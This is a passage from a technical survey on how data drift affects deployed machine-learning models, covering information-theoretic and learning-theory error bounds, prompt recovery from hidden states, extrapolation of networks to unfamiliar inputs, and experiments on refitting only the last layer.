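Drift can reduce usable information even when the encoder loses none. This happens with the encoder that keeps all three bits, even if the developer refits a linear head on current data, because no linear head can follow the full rule. Switching from day to night must change the answer from 1 to 0 if $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, and from 0 to 1 if $(x_1, x_2) = (0, 1)$. In a linear score, $x_3$ adds the same amount in both cases, so it can't lower one answer and raise the other. The best linear head gets one of the eight inputs wrong, which gives an accuracy of 97.5% at a night share of 0.1 and 87.5% at 0.5. Accuracy returns to 100% at a night share of 1, because the head can use $x_2$ alone. Mutual information stays at 1 bit throughout. An encoder that also supplied the products $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$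 would remove the problem, because the label equals $x_1 - x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$. The products add no information in Shannon's sense but make the existing information usable by a linear head, though training on daytime data doesn't reward an encoder for computing them.

How easily a real language model's features can be read depends on what the reader has access to. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all of its positions. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the model reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, or 97.5% with a longer and wider search.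 Most of the failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. Both methods use the model's weights and one vector for every token.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several language models and trained decoders to rebuild 512-token texts from only the last token's vector. The decoders got 5% to 6% of the tokens right. For a small transformer that Badger trained from scratch, the figure was 5.0%, compared with 4.7% for the same design with random weights. With 16-token texts, decoders for the larger models reached 35% to 40%. Encoders that Badger trained to preserve their input did much better on the 512-token texts, with 34% for a transformer and 77% for another architecture. These figures are lower bounds, since a stronger decoder might recover more. But predicting the next token seldom depends on more than a few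 earlier tokens, and Badger argues that this training objective gives a model little reason to store the rest in an accessible form.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) accepts that hidden states are in effect a lossless copy of the input. For that paper, the open question is how the recoverable information lies relative to the directions the model uses for prediction. The same question matters for drift, because information that new inputs make relevant may sit in directions that a linear head can use at once, or it may survive only in the far decimal places of the hidden state's values. Injectivity is compatible with both, so experiments that refit the head on shifted data are needed to tell which is the case.

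## Do theorems show that a deployed model must get worse?

Only a lower bound on error can show that a model must get worse. It gives an amount of error that no model of a certain kind can avoid, whereas an upper bound gives an amount that the error cannot exceed. Learning theory has both kinds of bound for changing data, and they are easy to confuse because many upper bounds grow as the data drift. But the error can stay at 5% even when its upper bound rises from 5% to 40%. The lower bounds do show that some error is unavoidable, though only for particular kinds of drift.

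### When the rule changes

The clearest lower bound is for concept shift, under which no predictor can be perfect on both old and new data. Federici and colleagues calculate the minimum cost. Let $t$ record which period an example comes from, with $t=1$ for training and $t=0$ for testing. Their Proposition 1 is

$$D\big(p^{\,t=1}_{y|x}\,\|\,q_{y|x}\big) + D\big(p^{\,t=0}_{y|x}\,\|\,q_{y|x}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{I(y;t \mid x)}{1-\alpha}$$

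The left side contains the model's training error and test error, measured as before by the excess log loss $D$ in bits. Here $q$ denotes the model's probabilities and $p$ the true ones in each period. On the right, $I(y;t \mid x)$ is the amount of concept shift, meaning the information the period adds about the label once the input is known. The number $\alpha$ is the smaller of the two periods' shares of all the data, $p(t=0)$ and $p(t=1)$, and $1-\alpha$ is the larger.

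The proof starts with the best single model for both periods. For each input, this model predicts a blend of the old and new label probabilities, weighted by how often the input occurs in each period. Its average excess loss is exactly $I(y;t \mid x)$, and no other single model has a lower one. This average weights each period's error by that period's share of the data, so it is at most $1-\alpha$ times the sum of the two errors.

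Suppose a revised blood-sugar threshold reverses the diagnosis for one patient in ten, the patients do not change, and each period supplies half the data. For the affected patients, knowing the period is enough to determine the diagnosis, so $I(y;t \mid x) = 0.1$ bits and the model's errors in the two periods must add up to at least 0.2 bits. A model that gives each diagnosis a 50% chance for these patients reaches this minimum, with an error of 0.1 bits in each period. But developers train on the old data, and a model that fits the old data perfectly makes all of its error after the change.

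The bound applies to a single set of predictions $q$, so retraining the model after the change can avoid it. The bound also requires the same inputs to occur in both periods. If every input includes a date, the input determines the period, and $I(y;t \mid x)$ is zero however much the rule changes. In principle, one model could then be right in both periods by using the date, although it could not learn the new rule from the old data.

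The same proof works with the features $z$ in place of the input $x$, so the lower bound also applies to some covariate shifts. A fixed encoder that merges inputs can turn covariate shift into concept shift in the features. The training and test errors of a stored head then add up to at least $I(y;t \mid z)/(1-\alpha)$. In the day-and-night example, with training by day, testing at night and equal amounts of data, the sum is at least 0.62 bits for any head that reads only $x_1$. Federici and colleagues also prove an upper bound. If $I(y;t \mid z)$ is small, a head that fits the training data stays close to the correct test predictions for feature values that occur in both periods.

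### When the inputs change and the rule does not

The best-known bound for a change of inputs is an upper bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier $h$ from some class $H$, such as all linear classifiers. Leaving out a term for sampling error, they show that

$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H} + \lambda$$

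where $\epsilon$ is the share of inputs that $h$ gets wrong. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how far the inputs have moved, but only as classifiers in $H$ could notice. Take two classifiers from $H$ and compare how often they disagree on old inputs with how often they disagree on new ones. Half the divergence is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total error, old plus new, that any single classifier in $H$ can achieve.

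To see why the bound holds, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ and $h^*$ both make few errors on old data, they seldom disagree there. Their rate of disagreement on new data can be higher by at most half the divergence. Since $h^*$ also makes few errors on new data, the error rate of $h$ there can be only slightly higher than their rate of disagreement.

An operator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled inputs, but computing the whole bound requires the new labels, because $\lambda$ depends on them. A large divergence also does not prove that the model has got worse. A classifier that is right on every possible input makes no errors under any covariate shift, even if the old and new inputs do not overlap.

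A small divergence doesn't prove safety either. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the classifiers are thresholds, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. The old inputs are 1,000 evenly spaced points, all labelled 0. The new inputs are 1,000 points between them, all labelled 1. The two sets are so finely interleaved that half the divergence is only about 0.001. One fixed rule labels all the points, so this is pure covariate shift. Yet a threshold that fits the old data gets essentially all the new points wrong. The upper bound still holds, because $\lambda$ is nearly 1.

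The general theorems of Ben-David, Luu and colleagues use the same construction against every learning algorithm. The learner receives any number of labelled old examples and unlabelled new inputs, and the old and new inputs don't overlap. There are two possible worlds. The old inputs have the same labels in both, but the new inputs all have label 1 in one world and label 0 in the other. The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier, and its error rates on the new inputs in the two worlds add up to 1. In at least one world, therefore, the error is at least one half, with probability at least one half over the data the learner receives. Some of these cases have an arbitrarily small divergence, and separate ones have an arbitrarily small $\lambda$. Covariate shift combined with only one of these, a small divergence or a small $\lambda$, is therefore not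 enough to guarantee low error on the new inputs.

The theorems show that without new labels, nobody can guarantee that a deployed model will not get worse. They do not show that any actual model does get worse, because they are lower bounds on worst-case error, and the worst case depends on the learner. A classifier that fails completely in one of the two worlds is perfect in the other.

Adapting to the new inputs doesn't remove the problem. A popular method reweights the old examples to resemble the new inputs and then retrains the model. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe a case where this lowers the error on new data from 100% to almost zero, and a nearly identical case where it raises the error from zero to almost 100%. The training data look the same in both cases and only the new labels differ, although in the harmful case the rule relating inputs to labels has changed. *On the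 Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the number of samples required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related. In some settings, however, most of those samples can be unlabelled new inputs, which are easy to collect.

### A model that keeps retraining

With a steady supply of new labels, the difficulty becomes how much of the past to use. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the standard setting. One labelled example arrives per step, and the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves by at most $\Delta$ per step in total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. The learner retrains on the latest $r$ examples. Its excess error, compared with the best classifier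 in its class, is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu}{r}} + r\Delta$$

where $\nu$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is: the largest number of points to which its classifiers can assign labels in every possible combination. A short window leaves too few examples to learn from, which makes $\sqrt{\nu/r}$ large. A long window includes examples from a distribution that no longer exists, which makes $r\Delta$ large.

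Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero shows that the bound is smallest when $r = (\nu/4\Delta^2)^{1/3}$, where it is about $1.9\,(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$. With all constants set to one, $\nu = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.0001$, the best window is about 630 examples and the bound is 0.19. The limited number of examples contributes 0.126 and their age contributes 0.063. The bound rises to 0.33 with a window of 100 examples and to 0.54 with a window of 5,000. If drift is 1,000 times slower, the best bound is only 10 times smaller, at 0.019, and reaching it requires a window of about 63,000 examples.

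The upper bound of 0.19 on the error rate doesn't rise with time, so a learner that keeps retraining under steady drift has the same guarantee in its tenth year as in its second. The guarantee for a frozen model does weaken with age, because its error rate can change by up to $\Delta$ at every step. With $\Delta = 0.0001$, the error rate can rise or fall by at most ten percentage points in 1,000 steps.

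Older methods required $\Delta$ in advance to choose the window. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm avoids this by comparing the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$. If both samples give nearly the same error estimates for all classifiers in the class, the algorithm doubles the window and repeats the test. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, it stops. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window, even though the algorithm never estimates how fast the data drift. If the drift is zero, the window keeps growing and the excess error tends to zero.

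### What drift forces on every learner

Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, proved a lower bound that holds even for learners with unlimited computing power. The input distribution is fixed, the labels have no noise, and the true rule changes its answer on at most a share $\Delta$ of inputs per step. This is pure concept shift. For linear classifiers with $n$ inputs, and for any target error $\epsilon$ below $1/e^2$ (about 0.135), no learner can guarantee an error of at most $\epsilon$ if

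$$\Delta > \frac{e^4\epsilon^2}{n}$$

Solving for the error gives a forced error of about $\sqrt{n\Delta}/e^2$. Linear classifiers with 9 inputs have VC dimension 10, as in the window example above. With $\Delta = 0.0001$, their forced error is about 0.4%, far below the ceiling of 19%. Part of the gap comes from loose constants, and part from the absence of noise in this setting. In this noise-free setting, Helmbold and Long's own algorithm comes within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

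The paper illustrates the proof with a water truck. The truck drives slowly along a dusty road and is either spraying or empty, with equal probability. Every minute, someone has to guess whether a random point on the road is wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first guess about a point behind the truck is a coin flip, but checking that point reveals whether the truck is spraying, which settles all later guesses. With $n$ trucks on $n$ roads, each independently spraying or empty, there are $n$ such coin flips.

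So the drift has to be unpredictable, because a guesser who knew which trucks were spraying would never be wrong, even though the road would get wetter just as fast. In the proof, nothing moves until roughly $\sqrt{n/\Delta}$ steps before the test, or 300 in the example. The theorem therefore shows that for arbitrarily late moments there is some history that makes error likely at that moment, but not that a single history keeps the error high forever.

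Barve and Long, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, let the whole joint distribution drift and compare the learner with the best classifier in a class of VC dimension $d$. A learner can guarantee an excess error of at most $\epsilon$ only if the drift per step is at most of order $\epsilon^3/d$. Some drift within the limit $\Delta$ therefore forces an excess error of order $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$. The best window achieves the same order, so no other use of old data can beat the window method by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For small $\Delta$, this is more error than in the truck problem, where one observation behind the truck is enough. With noisy labels, a learner needs many observations, and the rule keeps changing while it collects them.

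They also consider covariate shift, where only the inputs drift and a fixed rule labels them without noise. A learner that always uses a classifier consistent with its examples then reaches error $\epsilon$, provided that the input distribution moves by at most about $\epsilon^2/(d\log(1/\epsilon))$ per step. This upper bound is favourable to the learner because old examples are still correctly labelled, so slow drift does little damage to a model that keeps receiving labels.

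Drift also limits how well past results predict future ones. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) compares performance measured over $T$ steps with performance on the next step's distribution. The expected gap is at most of order $T^{-1/2} + C_T/T$, where $C_T$ is an upper limit on the total distance the data distribution moves, and some drifts make the gap that large. This does not mean that accuracy must fall, because steady improvement would also make past results a poor guide.

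### Does every single model become obsolete?

A recent paper makes a much broader claim. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, argues that any single model in a changing environment inevitably becomes obsolete, no matter how often someone retrains it, and that a population of randomly altered models can escape this fate. In the paper's model of drift, the data distribution stays constant for a while and then jumps, and nothing in the past data reveals the size or direction of the jump. Performance is measured by regret, the model's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any model in the class could have had at that step. Let $\omega$ be the average number of jumps per step and $\rho$ the expected regret immediately after a jump. Kruijssen's Theorem 2 states that if $\rho > 0$, the total expected regret over $T$ steps is at least

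$$\rho'\,\omega\,T - O(1)$$

where $\rho' \ge \rho$ also includes the losses while the model recovers, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$.

This lower bound is valid, but "obsolescence" is the wrong word for it, because if total regret grows in proportion to time, the average regret per step is constant. Suppose a jump comes every 1,000 steps and adds 0.3 to the loss, and the model incurs another 20 in total loss while it relearns. Its average regret is then about 0.02 per step for as long as it runs. The model makes mistakes after every jump, but it recovers and is no worse in the long run than it was at the start.

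In the same kind of environment, a frozen model must get steadily worse on average if the concept shift is a random walk. Let the correct answer be $y = bx$ plus noise, with inputs whose average square is 1, and let each jump add an independent random amount to $b$, with mean zero and variance $v$. After $k$ jumps, the frozen model's expected excess squared error is $kv$. A model that fully relearns $b$ before each jump has an expected excess of only $v$ just after the jump. The frozen model's decline levels off if something keeps $b$ within limits, as physical or biological constraints often would.

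The theorem requires $\rho > 0$. Kruijssen argues that unpredictable jumps guarantee this, because they change the best predictor in a way the model can't anticipate. But if only the inputs jump, and the class contains the true rule, the best predictor before the jump is still the best one afterwards. A model that has learned the rule then has no regret, so the theorem doesn't show that covariate shift makes models obsolete.

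It also doesn't follow that the result covers continuous drift, which Kruijssen treats as the limit of many tiny jumps. As the jumps shrink, $\rho$ shrinks too, and steady drift in one direction violates the assumption that past data don't help predict the next step.

The proposed remedy is a swarm of models with random changes to their weights. Theorem 4 proves that the best member of the swarm has a smaller expected gap after a jump than the unaltered model, and that this gap tends to zero as the swarm grows. However, nobody knows which member is best until data from after the jump arrive. At the moment of the jump, the swarm's combined prediction depends only on past data and on random numbers unrelated to the jump, so the lower bound in Theorem 2 still applies. The swarm could still recover faster, because some members may already be close to the new optimum. This fits Kruijssen's simulations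 with linear regression, where the altered swarm contained the best model after about 80% of the changes.

### Bounds on how much a frozen model's error can vary

Other theorems put an upper limit on the harm from drift. *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) starts from the idea that drift affects a frozen model only if the data move in a direction to which the model is sensitive. For example, if a model's score is $s(x) = 3x_1$, changing $x_1$ by 1 changes the score by 3, but changing $x_2$ by any amount has no effect.

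Let $X_t$ be the input at time $t$, $\dot X_t$ its velocity, and $R(t)$ the model's expected loss, or risk. The argument has three steps.

1. A quantity can vary over time only if it has a nonzero rate of change. For a deployment of length $T$, the variance of $R$ over time is at most $\frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T R'(t)^2\,dt$.
2. By the chain rule, $R'(t)$ is the average, over inputs, of the slope of the expected loss in the direction in which the input is moving.
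3. Landers assumes that this slope is at most a constant $\beta$ times the rate of change of the model's score. The score's rate of change is $J(X_t)\dot X_t$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the list of the score's slopes with respect to each input.

Together these give

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \;\le\; \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(X_t)\,\dot X_t\rVert^2\,dt$$

This is an upper bound on variation, and it does not show whether the risk rises or falls. If the risk rises steadily by an amount $A$, its variance is $A^2/12$, or about $0.083A^2$, and the first step gives an upper bound of $A^2/\pi^2$, or about $0.101A^2$. Both values are the same if the risk falls steadily by $A$. If the risk stays constant, its variance is zero, however high the risk is.

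The third step can fail even under pure covariate shift. As the inputs move, the probabilities of the labels may change from one input to the next while the model's score stays the same. Landers therefore adds a remainder $q_t$, which measures how much the expected loss changes for this reason:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) \;\le\; \frac{2T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \Big(\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J(X_t)\,\dot X_t\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,q_t^2\Big)\,dt$$

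Information loss appears in the remainder. If an encoder has discarded part of the input, the score has zero slope along that part, so movement there adds nothing to the first term. If that part becomes relevant to the label, the resulting drop in performance is entirely in the remainder. Making a model less sensitive reduces the first term but generally can't control the remainder.

In a simulation, Landers moved a single input $x$ from 0 to 2 and made the probability of label 1 equal to $\sigma(1 + cx)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ sets how strongly the label depends on the input. With $c = 0$, training the model to be insensitive to the movement cut the variance of the risk from 0.0092 to practically zero. With $c = 2$, the model was still almost insensitive, but the variance was 0.0055. In all 400 runs with $c$ above zero, the bound failed without the remainder and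 held with it.

Landers also tested the training method on real sensors, whose readings change as they age. The data come from 16 gas sensors over three years, in ten successive batches, with 128 measurements per sample, and the task is to identify which of five gases is present. Landers trained a small network on 1,610 samples from batches 1 and 2, used batches 3 to 5 to choose the settings, then froze the network and tested it on the 8,523 samples in batches 6 to 10. Landers estimated four directions of drift from differences between the early batches, and the training penalised the network's sensitivity along them. The table gives averages over ten runs. The loss is cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily.

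| Penalty on sensitivity | Average loss | Variance of loss across batches | Loss in the last batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.65 | 3.01 | 58% |
| Only along the four drift directions | 1.24 | 0.34 | 1.95 | 68% |
| Equal in all directions | 1.27 | 0.02 | 1.14 | 50% |
| Strong along drift directions, very weak elsewhere | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.49 | 66% |
| As above, with both penalties heavier | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 60% |

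The choice of directions mattered, because penalties along four random directions gave an average loss of 2.12 and an accuracy of 57%, about the same as no penalty. But the network with the most stable loss was also the least accurate, and stability is useful only if the model is already good. A classifier that gave each gas a probability of 20% for every sample would have a loss of about 1.61 (in natural-log units, the usual choice), and that loss would not vary.

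The experiment supports the training method better than it supports the theorem, because a sensor can give the same reading for a different gas once it has aged. That would be concept shift, which the theorem excludes. Results on two other datasets were weaker. For air-quality sensors, directions estimated before deployment reduced the variance in only four of ten runs. For electricity demand in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, random directions did about as well as estimated ones.

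### Movement of the features

Rajput (2026), in *The Matching Principle*, gives a similar guarantee for representations. Suppose a small change $n$ in the input leaves the label unchanged, and define embedding drift as the average squared distance that the features move:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x+n) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

Take any head $h$ whose output changes by at most $L$ times the distance its features move. Theorem 1 is

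$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|h(f(x+n)) - h(f(x))\big|^2 \;\le\; L^2 D$$

This follows from the definition of $L$. If the features typically move by 0.1 and $L = 3$, the head's output typically moves by at most 0.3. The bound is useful when one encoder serves many heads, because it covers all of them, including those not yet trained. It is again only an upper bound. When the changes are small, larger movement of the features guarantees a larger output change in some permitted head, but the output of the head in use may not depend on the directions in which the features moved.

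Rajput's Theorem 3 is closer to a lower bound. In a simple linear model, a training penalty reduces sensitivity only along the directions it covers. If the deployment data move along a direction it misses, some feature drift can remain no matter how heavy the penalty is. For example, if the label depends on a point's height and the noise after deployment is horizontal, a penalty on vertical sensitivity does not reduce sensitivity to that noise. An equal penalty in all directions covers every direction and divides the drift by $(1+2s)^2$, where $s$ is the strength of the penalty, so $s = 10$ reduces the drift by a factor of 441.

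Rajput proves this only for the linear model and relies on experiments for deep networks. The theorem is also about how much the representation moves, not about accuracy. In the linear model, an equal penalty reduces drift by shrinking the response to everything, including the height that determines the label. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every input has no embedding drift, but its output carries no information about the input. The gas-sensor network with equal penalties has a milder version of this problem, since its loss is stable but its accuracy is 50%.

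### Which drift forces error on which model

Below, "forced" means that a lower bound on error applies. For a single change, the bound is on the sum of the errors on the old and new data, so if a model fits the old data well, its error on the new data must be close to the bound or above it.

| Drift | Frozen model | Model retrained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs move, and the model is already right about all of them | None forced | None forced |
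| Inputs move to places that the training data did not cover | No guarantee without labels: some labellings give an error of at least one half, others none | Small error if the drift is slow, the rule is in the model's class and the labels have no noise |
| Inputs move so that merged inputs occur in new proportions and $P(y \mid z)$ changes | Forced on the stored head: at least $I(y;t \mid z)/(1-\alpha)$ | Refitting the head removes its own error, but any information loss remains until the encoder changes |
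| The rule changes once, for inputs that still occur | Forced: at least $I(y;t \mid x)/(1-\alpha)$ | Temporary, until enough new labels arrive |
| The rule keeps changing unpredictably | Forced, and growing on average if the rule follows a random walk | Forced in the worst case, at a level set by the speed of drift: about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ without label noise, $(d\Delta)^{1/3}$ in general |
| The rule keeps changing in a way that past data reveal | Forced, as for a single change | The lower bounds for unpredictable drift do not apply, since a learner can extrapolate |

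## What happens to learned features as inputs move away from the training data?

No theorem guarantees how a frozen network's features will behave on inputs unlike its training data, so this has to be tested by experiment. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images. They found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to approach a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. This pattern is more orderly than the erratic, high-confidence predictions many researchers expect.

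### Reversion to a constant guess

For a loss function $L$ and training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the best constant guess is

$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy loss, $f^*$ gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. With squared error, $f^*$ is the average label.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, which included photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, and tested them on shifted data. For example, they tested networks trained on ImageNet photographs with sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. The image networks were convolutional and the text network was a small transformer. The three losses were cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian loss, for which the network predicts a mean and a spread. To measure how unfamiliar the test data was, the researchers trained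 a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The classifier's score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if it can always tell them apart. The higher the score, the closer the networks' predictions came to $f^*$.

The evidence is weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. A transformer was tested on only one of the eight datasets, a collection of Amazon reviews, and the shifted test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to assign lower confidence to their wrong answers even on familiar data, so this selection may account for some of the trend.

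A layer multiplies its incoming features $\phi_i$ by a weight matrix $W_i$, adds a vector of constants $b_i$ called biases, and applies an activation function.

1. After training, each $W_i$ responds strongly to only a few directions in feature space, and the features of training inputs lie mostly along those directions.
2. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so $W_i\phi_i$ is smaller. The shrinkage compounds from layer to layer.
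3. The biases are the same for every input and don't shrink, so they make up a growing share of the activations.
4. Once little of the input's signal is left, the output is roughly what the biases alone would produce, which is close to $f^*$.

Kang and colleagues checked these steps by rotating the handwritten digits (MNIST) given to a four-layer network and adding noise to the small photographs (CIFAR-10) given to a 20-layer network. More rotation or noise made $\lVert W_i\phi_i\rVert^2$ smaller in the later layers and reduced the share of each feature vector that lay along the strongest directions of the weights. When they replaced the signal entering a late layer with zeros, the output was close to $f^*$. A 50-layer network for ImageNet showed the same shrinkage. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew as the inputs became less familiar, so not all outputs shrink towards zero.

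Suppose each of five layers preserves 90% of the signal's length for familiar inputs but only 60% for unfamiliar ones. After five layers, 59% of a familiar signal remains, but only 8% of an unfamiliar one. Now suppose the network diagnoses a disease, and 90% of its training patients were healthy. Its biases then add 2.2 to the log-odds of "healthy". The signal from a familiar sick patient might add −6, which leaves a 2% probability of "healthy". The signal from an equally sick but unfamiliar patient adds only about −0.8, so the probability of "healthy" rises to 80%. The constant guess is therefore cautious only if the training labels were fairly balanced.

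A theoretical analysis of deep, wide ReLU networks supports part of the mechanism. Under a simplified form of gradient descent, the weight matrices come to respond almost entirely to a single direction, so features outside it have little effect on the output. The final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It approximates the best constant guess if these examples have the same mix of labels as the full training set, which the analysis does not guarantee.

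The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues deliberately altered digits to fool the network, the features grew larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. They also tested a network that estimates age from faces. Blurring the faces moved its estimates towards the constant, but speckled noise moved them away from it, towards older ages. They suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The altered digits and the speckled faces both aligned well with directions that the weights amplify.

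### When the output does not settle

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that some training sets make the expected output of an infinitely wide ReLU network grow without limit far from the data. This is compatible with the theory of Kang and colleagues, which considers only inputs of length at most 1 and treats an unfamiliar input as one that points in a new direction. The proof instead concerns inputs that point in a familiar direction but become ever larger, like a camera image far brighter than any in training.

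Ziomek and colleagues also proved that a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, keeps the expected output bounded for every input. In their tests on one-dimensional data, small networks without it continued the local trend from the edge of the training data, while networks with it levelled off. A bounded output can still be wrong, and the theorem does not show that it will be near the best constant guess.

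*Exactness at Inference* (2026) considers a constant output more dangerous in one respect than an obviously too large one, because a plausible mid-range value attracts less suspicion. Kang and colleagues show how to make the constant useful. They gave a classifier 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same class earns an average of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points, so the best constant policy is to abstain. A network they trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. A standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

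None of this shows that the encoder has lost information. If unfamiliar inputs only produced feature vectors a tenth as long, a new head with weights ten times as large would undo the change. But inputs could also differ in directions to which a layer barely responds, and then no head could reliably recover those differences. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a sign of this problem. Training separated the digits the network had seen but left the unseen digits 5 to 9 entangled. However, the study examined gradients with respect to the weights, not activations.

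### Refitting only the head

Researchers test whether the encoder or the head causes the errors by keeping the encoder fixed, fitting a new head on labelled data from the new distribution, and measuring how much accuracy recovers. The remaining error comes from information that the encoder lost or that the new head is too simple to use.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this to networks that had learned a misleading cue. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 95% of the training images show a waterbird over water or a landbird over land, so the background usually predicts the label. The networks did badly on the rare combinations. The researchers then replaced the head with one fitted on a small set in which all combinations were equally common. The table compares accuracy on the worst-performing group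 with average accuracy, which is weighted by each group's share of the training data.

| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group: old head | Worst group: new head | Average: old head | Average: new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
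| Toxic comment or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The encoders had thus learned the relevant features, but the old heads gave them too little weight. The average fell because the cue was useful on the original mix of data.

A harsher test used images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. In training, the digit predicted the label perfectly and the network used nothing else, so its worst-group accuracy was 0% when the two halves disagreed. A new head could recover the lower picture well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. An encoder may fail to learn a complex cue if a much simpler one is enough in training.

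These tests change how often familiar elements occur together, which is a milder shift than new kinds of input. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested the larger shift with benchmarks that leave out one domain at a time, such as clip art or photographs from a particular source. They trained a 50-layer network on the other domains, froze it, and fitted a linear head on data from all domains, including the new one. Accuracy was about 10 to 15% higher than with the best methods that had no access to the new domain. It was usually close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, though a few domains showed a gap of about 5%. The same procedure did not reliably work on features taken from the network before it was trained on those domains, so the high accuracy was not just a result of having so many features that a linear head could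 fit anything.

Retraining a network's last layer doesn't always stop misleading cues from influencing its predictions. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to these cues.

### How irrelevant features get into an encoder

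An encoder can also learn features that don't help at all, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, showed. In their model, each input is a sum of core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are unrelated to it. A neuron in a ReLU network soon comes to respond mainly to one class. Let $a$ be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and let $z$ be the strength of a background feature. Training then changes the neuron's weight on the background in proportion to

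$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own class}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{other class}})\; a\, z\big]$$

where each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for examples of the named class and 0 otherwise. Suppose $z$ averages 0.5 in both classes, which are equally common. If the neuron is active for every input, the two classes contribute $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. If it is active only for its own class, they contribute $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$, so the neuron's weight on the background grows, although the background says nothing about the label. In linear networks the contributions cancel, and the problem does not arise.

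After deployment, the background may change sign and lower the neuron's input. If the input falls below zero, the ReLU blocks the core feature too. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can reach almost zero training loss and still have a substantial loss after such a shift. Their proof keeps the original head, so it does not establish how much a refitted head could recover.

Their experiments have a similar limitation. They trained new encoders on the original training data to reproduce the features of CLIP, a model known for its robustness to shifts. The copies performed about as well as CLIP on that data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. All the heads were trained on the original data, so the remaining gap could reflect features that moved as well as features that lost information.

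### Deep layers that compress too much

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found a likely source of real losses. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each layer of several image networks. In a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the seventh layer already supported 95% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, compressed the features until they varied substantially in only about as many directions as there were classes. This compression doesn't hurt performance on the original task, because ten clusters are enough to tell ten classes apart. But when they trained classifiers for ten classes the network had never seen, the last layer before the tunnel usually worked best, and accuracy declined in the layers after it.

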